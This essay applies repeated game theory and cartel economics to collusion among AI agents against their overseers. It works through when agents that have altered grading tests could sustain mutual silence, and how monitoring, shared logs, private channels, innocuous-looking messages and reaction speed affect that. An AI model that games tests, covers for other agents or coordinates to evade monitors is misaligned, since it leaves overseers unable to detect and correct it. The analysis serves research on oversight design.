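# Speed, transparency and coordination among AI agents against their overseers

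## Collusion against an overseer described as a game

Collusion among AI agents is coordination that serves the agents' own ends against the purpose their overseer set. An AI agent today is usually an LLM agent, a large language model that uses tools over many steps to run code, edit files and send messages. The overseer is the person, institution or system that sets the agents' task and can inspect, correct or stop them. Economists have long studied collusion, mostly among firms that fix prices. It became a topic in AI safety because many methods for keeping AI systems safe have one system check another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods rely on the systems not cooperating with each other. For example, code review fails as a check if an AI reviewer lets an AI programmer's shortcuts through, and the overseer may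 not notice.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to analyze when collusion among AI agents against an overseer would last.

### One round of silence or reporting

Suppose two agents work on the same project and have both broken a rule, say by altering the tests that grade their work. Each can stay silent or report the violation to the overseer. The numbers below show how much each agent values each outcome, whatever its goals. The first number in each cell is for the agent choosing the row.

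| | Other agent stays silent | Other agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Report** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both agents stay silent, each keeps what it gained from the violation. If only one reports, the overseer rewards that agent, which ends up better off than if both had stayed silent. The other agent ends up worse off than if there had been no violation. If both report, neither gains anything.

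In a single round, reporting is the better choice whatever the other agent does. It earns 3 instead of 2 if the other agent stays silent, and 0 instead of −1 if the other agent reports. So both report and get 0, although mutual silence would have given each 2. Mutual reporting is the only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, but the overseer wants the agents to defect, since cooperation, usually the preferred outcome, here means covering up.

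The argument assumes that the two agents choose independently, which is less obvious when they are copies of one model. Hammond and colleagues describe how an agent facing a near-duplicate of itself might reason, "The other will probably choose as I do, so if I stay silent, it will too." Some decision theorists endorse this reasoning and others reject it. Agents that do reason this way can both stay silent even when the game is played only once.

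### What repetition changes

Now suppose the same two agents face the choice repeatedly, with no known last round. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. A low δ may reflect impatience or doubt that another round will come.

Consider this strategy: stay silent until someone reports, and from then on report in every round. Game theorists call it grim trigger, and the idea of falling back for good on the one-round equilibrium goes back to Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. If both agents follow it, each earns 2 in every round, which is worth

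2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that reports instead earns 3 now and 0 in every later round. Silence is therefore at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3.

The numerator is the one-time gain from reporting, and the denominator is the difference between the reporter's payoff and what it gets once the silence has broken down. With δ = 0.2, silence is worth 2.5 and reporting is worth 3, so the arrangement fails. With δ = 0.5, silence is worth 4 and reporting is still worth 3, so it holds. The threat behind the arrangement is also credible, because once both agents have begun to report, an agent that went back to silence on its own would get −1 instead of 0.

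Mutual silence can thus be sustained in equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/3. This threshold is low. An agent that cared equally about all rounds but saw only a 40 percent chance of another one would meet it.

The result depends on there being no known last round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) explain in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect throughout. Nobody can punish a report made in the last round, so both agents report then. Because they will do so whatever happened earlier, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. However, a small doubt about the other player's payoffs can make cooperation possible again in a long but finite game.

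Collusion also requires the same agents to keep interacting. If the overseer removes the reported agent and gives the reporter a new partner that doesn't know its past, the reporter escapes punishment and does better by reporting at any δ.

### The folk theorem, and what it leaves open

Repetition can support outcomes other than mutual silence. By the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it, any average payoffs the game can produce can arise in equilibrium if players care enough about the future and each gets more than the others could hold it down to. In the example, an agent can always secure 0 by reporting. Permanent silence therefore qualifies, with 2 each, and so does taking turns reporting on each other, which averages about 1 each. Permanent mutual reporting is also an equilibrium, at every δ.

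Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version of the folk theorem in which all the threats are credible. It holds for any two-player game, but with more players it requires a further condition, which lets the group reward those who carry out a punishment.

The folk theorem predicts little because it allows so many equilibria, a multiplicity the economist Jean Tirole called "an embarrassment of riches". It doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will end up in, which is known as the problem of equilibrium selection. That is most of what an overseer needs to know, since δ ≥ 1/3 means that a cover-up could be stable but doesn't give the probability that one will occur.

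In experiments, people cooperate more often when an equilibrium can support cooperation, but many still don't. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers and 2,415 participants who played prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random. By their seventh repeated game, participants cooperated in the first round 49 percent of the time where an equilibrium could support cooperation and 14 percent where none could.

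The survey also estimates how often people cooperate in the first round of a game whose payoffs have the same proportions as the silence-or-report example. For people playing their fifteenth repeated game, the predicted rate is 20 percent at δ = 0.105, 50 percent at δ = 0.5 and 81 percent at δ = 0.895. For beginners, the rates are 49, 55 and 62 percent. So cooperation rises gradually as δ increases past the threshold, and it responds to δ mainly once people have learned the game.

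Why would anyone report when silence is sustainable? Because the calculation above took the partner's silence for granted. Suppose instead that the partner follows grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always reports. Following grim trigger then earns 2/(1 − δ) with probability *p* and −1 otherwise, while always reporting earns 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Silence is the better bet when

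*p* ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

At δ = 1/3, silence is an agent's best reply only if it is certain that its partner will also stay silent. The required probability falls to 50 percent at δ = 1/2 and to about 6 percent at δ = 0.9. Game theorists call a strategy risk-dominant when it is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy, so silence is risk-dominant only when δ is at least 1/2.

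The −1 does not affect the threshold of 1/3, but the more an agent loses when its partner turns on it, the surer it has to be of its partner before it stays silent. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that cooperation was rare in a treatment where this loss was very large, although equilibrium could support it, and that high rates appeared only where cooperation was robust to doubt about the other player. The players were people in a laboratory playing for money, and their cooperation harmed nobody, so the percentages should not be read as forecasts for AI agents.

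### A dilemma or a coordination problem

So far each agent has been tempted to report, but agents may not have this temptation. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of AI safety took place, distinguish cooperation from coordination. Cooperation means acting for the common good despite a private temptation not to, while coordination means choosing actions that fit together. For example, drivers coordinate by all keeping to the same side of the road, and none of them is tempted to switch.

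Hammond and colleagues apply the same distinction to collusion. The textbook cases are dilemmas, in which firms have a reason to undercut one another but gain if they all resist it. AI agents may also have complementary interests, and the problem then is that they are jointly misaligned, sharing a goal that the overseer does not. If both agents in the example valued the violation so much that betraying a silent partner was worth less than 2 to them, mutual silence would be an equilibrium in a single round. The agents would need no threats, and δ would not matter. Each agent would only have to learn that the other existed, shared its aim and was ready to act on it.

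A larger reward for reporting works when agents face a dilemma, but it has little effect on agents that would not report for any reward on offer. Keeping those agents from finding one another might prevent them from colluding.

The distinction is less sharp in practice, because repetition turns a dilemma into something close to a coordination problem. Once δ is high enough, an agent that is confident its partner will stay silent has no incentive to report. The agents still need that confidence, which is why Dal Bó and Fréchette treat infinitely repeated games as, in a way, coordination games.

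### Is collusion more than cooperation someone dislikes?

Collusion has no agreed definition. Hammond and colleagues say the word generally refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and for AI systems they settle on "unwanted cooperation". *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal definition, in which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) object that this definition requires intention and assumes exact knowledge of every agent's incentives. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) starts from the usual economic definition, a coordinated departure from prescribed rules to gain an advantage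 over others.

Some AI safety researchers doubt that collusion is distinct from cooperation. If an AI reviewer catches an AI agent trying to break into a data centre and a human auditor shuts the agent down, the reviewer and the auditor have acted jointly at the intruder's expense. They have therefore colluded under the victim definition, but nobody would call it that, because nobody is on the intruder's side. On this view, collusion is just cooperation that the speaker dislikes. Companies also train agents to work together on large projects, and the same skills would help agents conspire.

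The main way to distinguish collusion from other coordination is by its secrecy. A reviewer that tells every agent it will report violations is not colluding, because it has made no hidden pact. This definition covers most of what people fear, at least while people can stop whatever they discover. But it also includes planning a surprise party, and it excludes agents that coordinate against their task in messages that weren't hidden but that nobody happened to read.

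The sceptics seem right about the game's structure. The payoff table doesn't show which side deserves to win, and the conditions that sustain silence about a violation would sustain honest teamwork equally well. When we define collusion by the overseer's purpose, we accept this and take the overseer's side. In practice, a measure that breaks up collusion may still break up useful cooperation too. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem and list it as an open challenge.

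### Playing agents off against one another

If AI agents have goals that differ from people's, their goals probably also differ from one another's. An overseer might exploit that by giving each agent something to gain from reporting the others. Competition authorities do something similar to cartels by granting immunity to the first firm to confess and heavily penalizing the rest. Idowu and colleagues call the result a "race to confess" and propose an equivalent for AI agents.

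Critics reply that goals can differ without being opposed. In the example, the pair gets a total of 4 if both stay silent, 2 if one reports and 0 if both report. A pact would be useless only if one agent's gain were always the other's loss, which is rarely true of agents whose aims merely differ. Both can prefer an overseer who knows less, and they can share the gains. The critics add that highly capable agents could bargain with one another faster than with people, predict one another better and perhaps inspect one another's code, which would leave people out of the agreement.

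Defenders of the idea answer that this makes collusion possible but far from inevitable. The overseer chooses how many agents there are, how much they differ, which channels connect them and whether they remember earlier rounds. A single honest agent also ends any cover-up that needs every agent to stay silent.

By the folk theorem, silence can be an equilibrium even among entirely selfish agents, so rivalry alone does not protect the overseer. Reporting is also always an equilibrium, so agents will not necessarily keep quiet just because they are clever. The outcome depends on how much the agents value future payoffs and what they expect of one another, both of which depend partly on how the system is built.

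### Visible to whom?

AI agents may differ from human conspirators in what they can observe, how fast they can respond and whether they can read one another's code. All three affect the calculation above. Grim trigger deters a report only if the other agent finds out about it, and noisy or partial information can set off punishment when nobody has reported. A short reaction lag, the time between one agent's action and the earliest response by another, gives a reporter less time to collect its payoff of 3 before the punishment starts. An agent that can read its partner's program before acting can make its silence depend on what it finds there, which is the idea behind program equilibrium. An overseer can influence these conditions to some extent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, includes work on what to reveal to which agents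 and on limits to how often agents may act.

Game theorists use "monitoring" to mean what agents can see of one another, while oversight is what the overseer can see of the agents and do about it. Idowu and colleagues note that stable collusion needs members who can detect cheating among themselves, and that it thrives where outside scrutiny is weak. A private message channel improves monitoring without improving oversight. A confidential reporting line strengthens oversight without helping agents monitor one another. The overseer learns of a report and the partner may not, which weakens the partner's threat of punishment. A log that everyone can read strengthens both monitoring and oversight, so its net effect on collusion is hard to predict. Regulators of human markets face the same problem with published prices, which help to expose corruption but also let cartel members check that nobody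 is cheating.

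## What agents can see of one another: results from repeated games

The 1/3 threshold assumes that an agent always learns of its partner's report. In a real system, agents may see little of what the others do. Economists have studied the same problem in cartels since 1964, when George Stigler argued that secret price cutting is the greatest obstacle to collusion among established firms.

### Reports that the partner may miss

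Suppose an agent notices its partner's report with probability *q* and never suspects a report that did not happen. It can't tell from its own payoff whether its partner reported, because the −1 arrives late or is obscured by other gains and losses. Once it notices a report, both agents report from then on.

Reporting gains an agent 1 in the current round, since it earns 3 instead of 2. With probability *q* it then forgoes 2 in every later round, a loss worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Silence is therefore at least as good when 2*q*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or

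δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1/(2*q*).

With *q* = 1, this gives δ ≥ 1/3 as before. With *q* = 0.25, δ/(1 − δ) must be at least 2, so δ must be at least 2/3. An agent that reports in every round until its partner notices faces the same condition, so reporting repeatedly doesn't help it.

Poor monitoring raises the threshold for δ but does not rule out collusion. Agents that would notice only one report in a hundred can still sustain silence if δ is slightly above 0.98. While the arrangement lasts, each agent still earns the full 2 per round, because nobody has to carry out the threat.

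### Punishment when nobody has reported

An agent that cannot see reports has to infer them, perhaps from an unexpected inspection or a drop in its reward. Such things also happen when nobody has reported. Let *f* be the probability of an alarm after a round in which both agents stayed silent, let *q* now be the probability of an alarm after one of them reported, and suppose both agents see every alarm. Under grim trigger the first false alarm ends the silence for good. The arrangement is then worth 2/(1 − δ(1 − *f*)) to each agent instead of 2/(1 − δ), and silence is an equilibrium only when

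δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2*q* − 3*f*).

With *q* = 0.25 and *f* = 0.05, the threshold for δ rises from 0.67 to 0.74. The agents' average payoff falls by a larger proportion, from 2 a round to 1.38 at δ = 0.9. If *f* is 1/6 or higher, no δ below 1 meets the threshold.

Agents punish here even though, in equilibrium, each knows that the other has kept to the arrangement. Green and Porter (1984) explain why in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Their cartel members choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which can fall because a member overproduced or because demand was weak. They agree that whenever the price drops below a trigger price, all of them will return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then resume collusion. In equilibrium, no member ever cheats, and every member knows that a low price reflects weak demand. They still go through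 with the price war, because if they let low prices pass, each of them would have a reason to overproduce. During the price war, no member gains by keeping its output lower, since competitive output is each firm's best reply to the competitive output of the others.

The two agents also do better with punishments of limited length than with permanent ones. With the same alarm probabilities and δ = 0.9, four rounds of mutual reporting after each alarm deter betrayal, but three do not. With four, the agents average about 1.73 a round.

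In Green and Porter's model, price wars keep a cartel stable. Green and Porter saw a lesson in this for regulators, because economists had read price wars as signs that a cartel was failing, and some had concluded that an industry with frequent price wars needed no intervention. Green and Porter thought the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fitted the model.

An overseer could make the same mistake about a burst of reports from agents that had long been silent. The burst might mean that a cover-up had collapsed, or it might be a scheduled punishment, after which the silence would resume. In the numerical example, a false alarm comes once in every 20 silent rounds on average, so the overseer would get about four rounds of honest reports in every 24.

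The model requires a stable environment, a noisy signal that every member sees, and members who cannot punish one another individually. A team of agents comes close to this if it receives a common score and its members cannot see who did what. The agents would also need to settle on what triggers punishment and how long it lasts. Green and Porter find it natural to assume an explicit agreement, because the arrangement is complicated and requires close coordination.

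Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, worked out which trigger and which punishment are best for the colluders in symmetric equilibria of Green and Porter's model. They replaced the whole future of the game with the value that each player can expect from the next round onward after each possible signal, which turns the repeated game into a family of one-round games. An optimal arrangement needs only two regimes, each with its own level of output. After every price, the members go either to the best equilibrium available or to the worst. Intermediate punishments work less well for them, because a milder punishment has to follow a wider range of prices to deter cheating, and the additional prices are weaker evidence that anyone cheated.

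In *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*, Karabegovic (2024) applied this method to a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the silence-or-report game. After each round, both players see the same signal, which is either good or bad. The good signal appears with probability 2/3 if both cooperated, 1/2 if one defected and 1/4 if both defected. For any δ up to 0.8, permanent mutual defection is the only outcome supported by equilibria in which players respond to these signals. With perfect monitoring, a δ of 1/3 was enough to sustain cooperation.

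At δ = 0.9 Karabegovic's algorithm finds a larger set of payoffs. Joint punishment can't explain this, because in the notation above *f* is 1/3 and *q* is 1/2, so the threshold for grim trigger is exactly 1, and shorter punishments do no better. Any other equilibrium at 0.9 must therefore treat the two players differently at some point, for instance by having one stay silent while the other reports.

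### Knowing who reported

Treating players differently works best when the players can tell who deviated. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, made this the central condition for extending the folk theorem to games where all players see the same noisy signals but not one another's actions. The condition requires action profiles at which no deviation by one player produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by another. If such profiles exist, sufficiently patient players can sustain any payoffs that the ordinary folk theorem allows.

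When both agents are meant to stay silent, an alarm that shows only that somebody reported fails this test, because a report by either agent makes the alarm equally likely. A log entry that names one agent as the reporter passes, even if the name is sometimes wrong.

The difference is how much a punishment lowers the colluders' joint payoff. If they cannot tell who reported, both have to be punished, and their joint payoff falls from 4 to 0 while the punishment lasts. If suspicion falls on one agent, that agent can make amends by staying silent while its partner reports and collects 3. The joint payoff then falls only to 2, and the partner has good reason to go along. The suspect accepts the loss because refusing would leave it worse off.

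*Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, by Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004), models firms that see one another's sales but not one another's prices. Total demand is fixed, and customers respond to differences in price. In this model, the firms cannot deter price cuts by threatening a price war whenever one of them captures more than, say, 70 percent of the market. A firm that cuts its price slightly makes its own share more likely to pass 70 percent and its rival's share less likely to do so. The two effects cancel exactly, so the price cut does not change the risk of a price war. Punishing all firms alike therefore cannot sustain collusion at any discount factor. Collusion is possible if firms that sold too much compensate those that sold too little. The citric acid cartel did this through sales among its members, and it hired an international accounting firm to audit the sales figures.

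Two agents that see only how an overseer divides a fixed budget between them would be in a similar position. The cancellation would not be exact, because an agent either reports or doesn't, but punishing both agents for any lopsided split would still be a weak deterrent.

Antitrust law relies on the same idea. Authorities object when competitors exchange data on their individual prices or sales, but let them exchange totals, perhaps through a third party. As Awaya and Krishna (2020) describe the reasoning in *Information exchange in cartels*, collusion is difficult when nobody can identify the firm that cut its price. Whether AI agents can identify a defector depends mostly on how the system keeps its records. A shared log that attributes each action to a particular agent lets colluders identify one that deviates. This is much harder when they see only a shared outcome, or when many copies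 of a model post in a channel under one identity.

### When each agent sees something different

So far, both agents have seen the same alarm. Under private monitoring, each agent sees only its own evidence, which makes punishment harder to coordinate. If an agent's alarm goes off while it believes its partner is keeping to the arrangement, it must conclude that the alarm is false. The partner probably noticed nothing and will stay silent in the next round. Reporting now would look to the partner like an unprovoked betrayal, so the agent would rather ignore the alarm. But if both agents ignore every alarm, neither will be punished for reporting.

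Theorists have proved folk theorems for private monitoring too, using strategies that get around this problem when players are patient enough. Talking is a simpler remedy. Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On communication and collusion*, studied Stigler's original setting, in which firms cannot observe their rivals' prices or sales. They held the discount factor fixed and compared equilibria with and without "cheap talk", messages that cost nothing to send and nobody can verify. Under certain conditions, firms that talk can come close to perfect collusion, while no equilibrium without talk gets near it.

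Unverifiable messages can help firms keep prices high, even though a firm that secretly cuts its price can also lie about its sales. A firm can infer little about its rival's price from its own sales. But when both firms keep their prices high, their sales rise and fall together, and when one undercuts the other, this correlation weakens. If the firms announce their sales to each other, honest figures will usually match as long as both keep their prices high. A firm that has cut its price can no longer guess what its rival sold, so it cannot invent a matching figure, and mismatched figures can set off a price war.

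Communication is therefore valuable when each agent's private evidence is too noisy to expose a betrayal by itself, and when the agents' evidence is closely correlated while everyone cooperates and less so otherwise. Agents with a private channel could meet both conditions. Suppose an overseer normally inspects two agents' work about equally often, but changes how it treats one of them after a report. Neither agent could learn much from its own inspections, but they could learn more by comparing them. If the overseer scheduled inspections independently at random, the agents would learn little from the comparison.

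This kind of talk might also be hard to recognize, because the agents would be exchanging ordinary remarks about how their work was going, much as the firms in the model exchange sales figures.

### Cartels that hide information from their own members

Several real cartels deliberately kept members from seeing one another's individual figures, which suggests that better monitoring doesn't always help a cartel. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed around a calculator into which each firm secretly entered its sales, so that they could see only the total. In the plasterboard and copper plumbing tube cartels, members gave their figures to an intermediary that returned only aggregate statistics. These cartels were plainly illegal, so it is hard to explain the secrecy among members as an attempt to comply with antitrust law.

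Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), who describe these cases in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, suggest another explanation. In their account, information makes betrayals easier to detect and helps members adapt the collusive plan to current conditions, but it also helps each member choose the most profitable time and way to betray the others.

A change to the silence-or-report game shows how the third effect works. Suppose that agents always learn of reports, and that the payoff for reporting on a silent partner is 2.5 or 3.5 with equal probability, depending on how serious the partner's violation was in that round. An agent that cannot see the seriousness of the violation expects to gain 1 by reporting, as before, and silence holds if δ ≥ 1/3. If both agents have a log that shows the seriousness, each knows in the serious rounds that it would gain 1.5 by reporting, so silence in those rounds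 requires δ ≥ 3/7, or about 0.43. At δ = 0.4, the agents can therefore sustain the cover-up only without the log.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a theorem of this kind for cartels in which each firm sells only in its home market. In the choline chloride cartel, for example, European firms left North America and North American firms left Europe. Under the theorem, better information about rivals never lowers the discount factor needed to sustain the arrangement and, under further technical conditions, strictly raises it. The theorem assumes that each firm is certain to find out if anyone enters its home market, needs only its own costs and its own past demand to set its price there, and observes its rivals' costs. It also assumes that signals about one firm's price reveal nothing directly about another's. These assumptions rule out the ways better information could help the cartel, so only its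 harmful effects remain.

The economist Michihiro Kandori had proved a seemingly opposite result, that when players condition their actions only on signals everyone sees, more precise signals can never shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs. This is because the players can always agree to act as if the signals were less precise. The argument fails when players have private information, because nobody can make an agent act as if it did not know something.

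When Sugaya and Wolitzky relax the assumption that firms always detect entry, information both helps and harms the cartel, and collusion is easiest at an intermediate level of transparency. The cartel's best level is lower when demand changes slowly, because firms can then learn more from past data about where entry would be profitable. In a different example, where information also helps firms set their own prices, firms want more information the more patient they are.

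Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that transparency can hurt a cartel in an unchanging environment, but their proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149 and relies on an intermediary that advises the firms. However, they find that full transparency is best for the cartel in some standard models of competition with linear demand.

Further evidence comes from *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, in which Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner examine a bidding ring that, when it worried about defection, kept the winning bid secret from the members it had chosen to lose. A member that wanted to steal the contract did not know how low to bid, so it risked betraying the ring without winning anything.

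An intermediary can conceal information on a group's behalf by deciding what each member learns. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), a pricing algorithm observes demand or costs and discloses to competing firms only what maximizes their joint profit from collusion. Its best policy is to reveal conditions up to a cutoff and withhold the details above it, so that firms can't tell when undercutting would be most profitable. An orchestrator, an agent that gives other agents tasks and context, could do something similar if it were one of the colluders.

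The 2018 theorem applies only partly to shared logs. Its most important assumption, that agents already know when a partner has betrayed them, is plausible where a report leads to visible correction of the reported agent. In that case, more detail about the partner's violations would mainly show each agent when it would gain most from reporting. Where agents would otherwise miss most reports, a log that records them raises *q*, and this could easily outweigh the effect of the added detail. At *q* = 0.25 the original game needs δ ≥ 2/3. A log that revealed every report and the seriousness of every violation would lower the threshold to 3/7, even though it would also strengthen the temptation to report.

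### Large groups

In a big enough group, one agent's report can be hard to distinguish from noise. In the silence-or-report game, an agent gains 1 by reporting and can later lose at most 2δ/(1 − δ). The threat of punishment can therefore deter a report only if reporting raises the probability of punishment by at least (1 − δ)/(2δ), which is 5.6 percentage points at δ = 0.9. Suppose that many agents face similar stakes and see only a running total of reports, with normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of ten reports. One more report then changes the probability of any reading or range of readings by at most about 4 points, so no punishment rule based on the total can deter it.

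Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, prove a general version. They take differential privacy, a limit used in computer science on how far one person's data can affect a computation's output, and apply it to how far one player's action can change the probability of any signal. For a fixed discount factor, if that influence is small enough, players in every equilibrium behave in each round almost as though the game were played only once, which in the silence-or-report game means reporting.

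The theorem covers both public and private signals, but it requires noise. Without noise, the other members of a large group can see and punish even a tiny deviation. The theorem also holds δ fixed as the group grows, so it leaves open what happens in large groups that are also very patient.

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) lets both change together. The result depends on the ratio

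(1 − δ)*N*/*C*,

where *N* is the number of players and *C* is the channel capacity of their monitoring, the most information that their signals can carry about what individual players did. When the ratio is large, cooperation is impossible. Doubling the size of a group therefore has to go with twice as much information or half as much impatience. A single alarm that is either on or off carries at most one bit, however many agents it covers.

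Groups that rely on collective punishment do far worse, because the patience they need to cooperate grows almost exponentially with their size. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this a near-impossibility result. A related theorem rules out collusion among firms that act very frequently on continuously noisy signals.

Large groups do cooperate in practice, usually by monitoring individual members. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel, organizes more than 7,000 producers and accounts for over 90 percent of Canadian production. It checks each member's sales. Producers who break the rules may have their sugar shacks searched and their syrup impounded, and can eventually lose their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky know of no evidence that fear of a general price war makes producers comply.

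A group may be able to sustain cooperation by checking only some of its members each round. Suppose a group of *N* agents picks *M* members at random each round, and everyone learns exactly what those members did. Cooperation is then possible if *M* is large compared with (1 − δ)*N* log *N*. For 1,000 agents with δ = 0.999, that quantity is about 7, so checking a small fraction of the group could be enough.

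An overseer can therefore be somewhat reassured by having many agents if they share only a noisy overall result, but should be much less reassured if they share a log that names them. No agent would have to read the whole log. If a few agents checked random entries and posted their findings in a common channel, the group would have roughly the kind of monitoring that the theorem requires.

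## How reaction speed changes what can be sustained

So far a round has had no particular length. To bring in the reaction lag Δ, suppose that a round lasts Δ hours and that the payoffs in the silence-or-report table are hourly rates. Each agent earns 2 per hour while both stay silent, and a reporter earns 3 per hour until its partner responds. If agents discount the future at a rate of r per hour, the discount factor is

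δ = e^(−rΔ).

A shorter lag raises δ even if the agents are no more patient, because the next round comes sooner. When agents see one another's actions exactly, silence requires δ ≥ 1/3, which now means

Δ ≤ ln 3 / r, or about 1.1/r.

Under perfect monitoring, then, faster reaction helps colluders, because a reporter has less time to profit before its partner responds.

### An overseer who intervenes at random

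Doubt about whether the interaction will continue works in the same way as impatience. Suppose the overseer ends the interaction at random, λ times per hour on average, whatever the agents do, and both agents earn nothing afterwards. The interaction survives a round with probability e^(−λΔ), so δ becomes e^(−(r+λ)Δ) and the condition for silence becomes

Δ ≤ ln 3 / (r + λ).

As an invented example, suppose the agents have no impatience of their own (r = 0). If the overseer intervenes every 10 hours on average, silence is sustainable when the agents respond within about 11 hours. If the overseer intervenes every 5 hours, they must respond within about 5.5 hours. Doubling the rate of intervention would therefore make a pact of silence unsustainable for agents that take eight hours to respond.

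It would make almost no difference to agents that respond in ten seconds. Their δ falls from 0.9997 to 0.9994, and the overseer would have to intervene every nine seconds on average to push it below 1/3. The agents also need only slightly more trust in each other. Silence is the better choice for an agent that gives its partner a 0.01 percent chance of cooperating when δ is 0.9997, and a 0.03 percent chance when δ is 0.9994.

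More frequent intervention still limits the damage by shortening the cover-up, which cuts each agent's expected gain from 20 to 10. But it gives the agents no more reason to report than they had before. Slowing the agents down would change Δ itself.

### Good news and bad news

When monitoring is noisy, speed also has a second effect: agents that decide more often have less new evidence for each decision. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) separated three changes that economists had tended to treat as one: a lower interest rate, a shorter period before players can change their actions, and a shorter delay before they receive accumulated information. The three are equivalent under perfect monitoring. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder once the interest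 rate is low.

The model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which signals arrive one at a time, at random moments, and the players always punish jointly. The effect of speed depends on whether a signal is bad news, which arrives more often when someone has defected, or good news, which arrives more often when everyone has cooperated.

In a bad-news version of the silence-or-report game, both agents see an alarm that goes off every 20 hours on average while they stay silent and every 2 hours while one of them is reporting. An alarm is unlikely in a very short round, but it is always ten times as likely if one of them reported. The agents can punish after an alarm and do nothing otherwise. If they punish no more than deterrence requires, each gets an average payoff of about 1.89 per hour, however short the rounds become.

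Agents that decide only every 10 hours can do better, because they can ignore one or two alarms and punish only after three, which rarely occur by chance. Their average rises to about 1.98, provided they are patient enough that a punishment that may be 10 hours away still deters them.

Good-news signals are much less useful to fast agents. Suppose the signal is instead a clean inspection, which arrives every hour on average while both agents stay silent and every two hours while one is reporting. The agents can punish only when no clean inspection arrives. Almost every one-minute round passes without one, whether or not anybody reported, so the agents would have to punish constantly to deter reporting. With these numbers, joint punishment cannot sustain silence if rounds are shorter than about 49 minutes, however patient the agents are. With four-hour rounds, patient agents could average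 1.84.

If an agent is visibly corrected after its partner reports it, the correction is bad news in this sense, and quick agents can use it to sustain coordination. They would struggle to do so if a report only made rewards arrive less often, because the rewards are good news.

### Continuous noise

Many signals are neither kind of event. A market price or a team's running score moves all the time, and each small movement reveals little. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, prove that speed can then make collusion impossible. Two firms sell an identical product, and each sets its output every Δ units of time while seeing only the market price. The result needs three conditions together:

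- New, noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events.
- The firms can respond to it quickly.
- It depends only on total output, and not on what each firm produced.

As Δ approaches zero, the most the firms can earn in equilibrium falls to what they would earn without colluding. The proof covers equilibria in which firms respond to the prices they both see.

The argument for joint punishment compares how fast several quantities shrink as the rounds get shorter.

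1. Cheating for one round brings a gain proportional to Δ. Since punishments have a limited size, cheating must raise the probability of a price war by an amount that is also proportional to Δ, or it will not deter anyone.
2. A shorter round gives the noise less time to average out. Measured against that noise, cheating lowers the average price by an amount proportional only to √Δ.
3. The best test starts a price war when the price falls below a cutoff. Cheating shifts the bell curve of possible prices slightly to the left. The extra probability below the cutoff is roughly the size of the shift times the height of the curve at the cutoff. The shift is proportional to √Δ and the product has to be proportional to Δ, so the height must be proportional to √Δ as well.
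4. The probability of a price war when nobody cheated is the area under the curve below the cutoff, which shrinks almost as slowly as the height does, roughly as √Δ. What the firms gain from a round of collusion shrinks as Δ, which is much faster.

If the firms move 100 times as often, each round of collusion earns a hundredth as much, but the risk of a mistaken price war in each round falls only to about a tenth. Mistaken price wars then happen roughly ten times as often per year. When rounds are short enough, these price wars wipe out all the gains from collusion. Bad news that arrives as separate events avoids this problem, because the chance of a false alarm and the deterrence from punishing bad news both shrink in proportion to the round length Δ.

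The firms cannot avoid price wars by treating each other differently. Suppose they take turns, with one producing the monopoly quantity while the other produces nothing. To stop the idle firm from secretly producing, they agree that the monopolist will keep its turn for longer whenever the price is low. The monopolist then gains from a low price, so it overproduces. Because the price reflects only total output, any reward that deters one firm from overproducing encourages the other to do so. Payments between the firms fail for the same reason.

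Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that collusion can fail in this way even when everyone can tell whether the firms are colluding. In a version of the model where prices adjust gradually, the price level shows this, but the firms still lack prompt evidence that one of them has just started to cheat. Similarly, two AI agents might see that their cover-up has held for weeks and still be unable to deter either one from reporting it in the next minute.

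According to *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021), Georgiadis showed that the result also extends to some joint projects that are not repeated games, as long as the partners behave symmetrically.

### Why fast colluders cannot wait for better evidence

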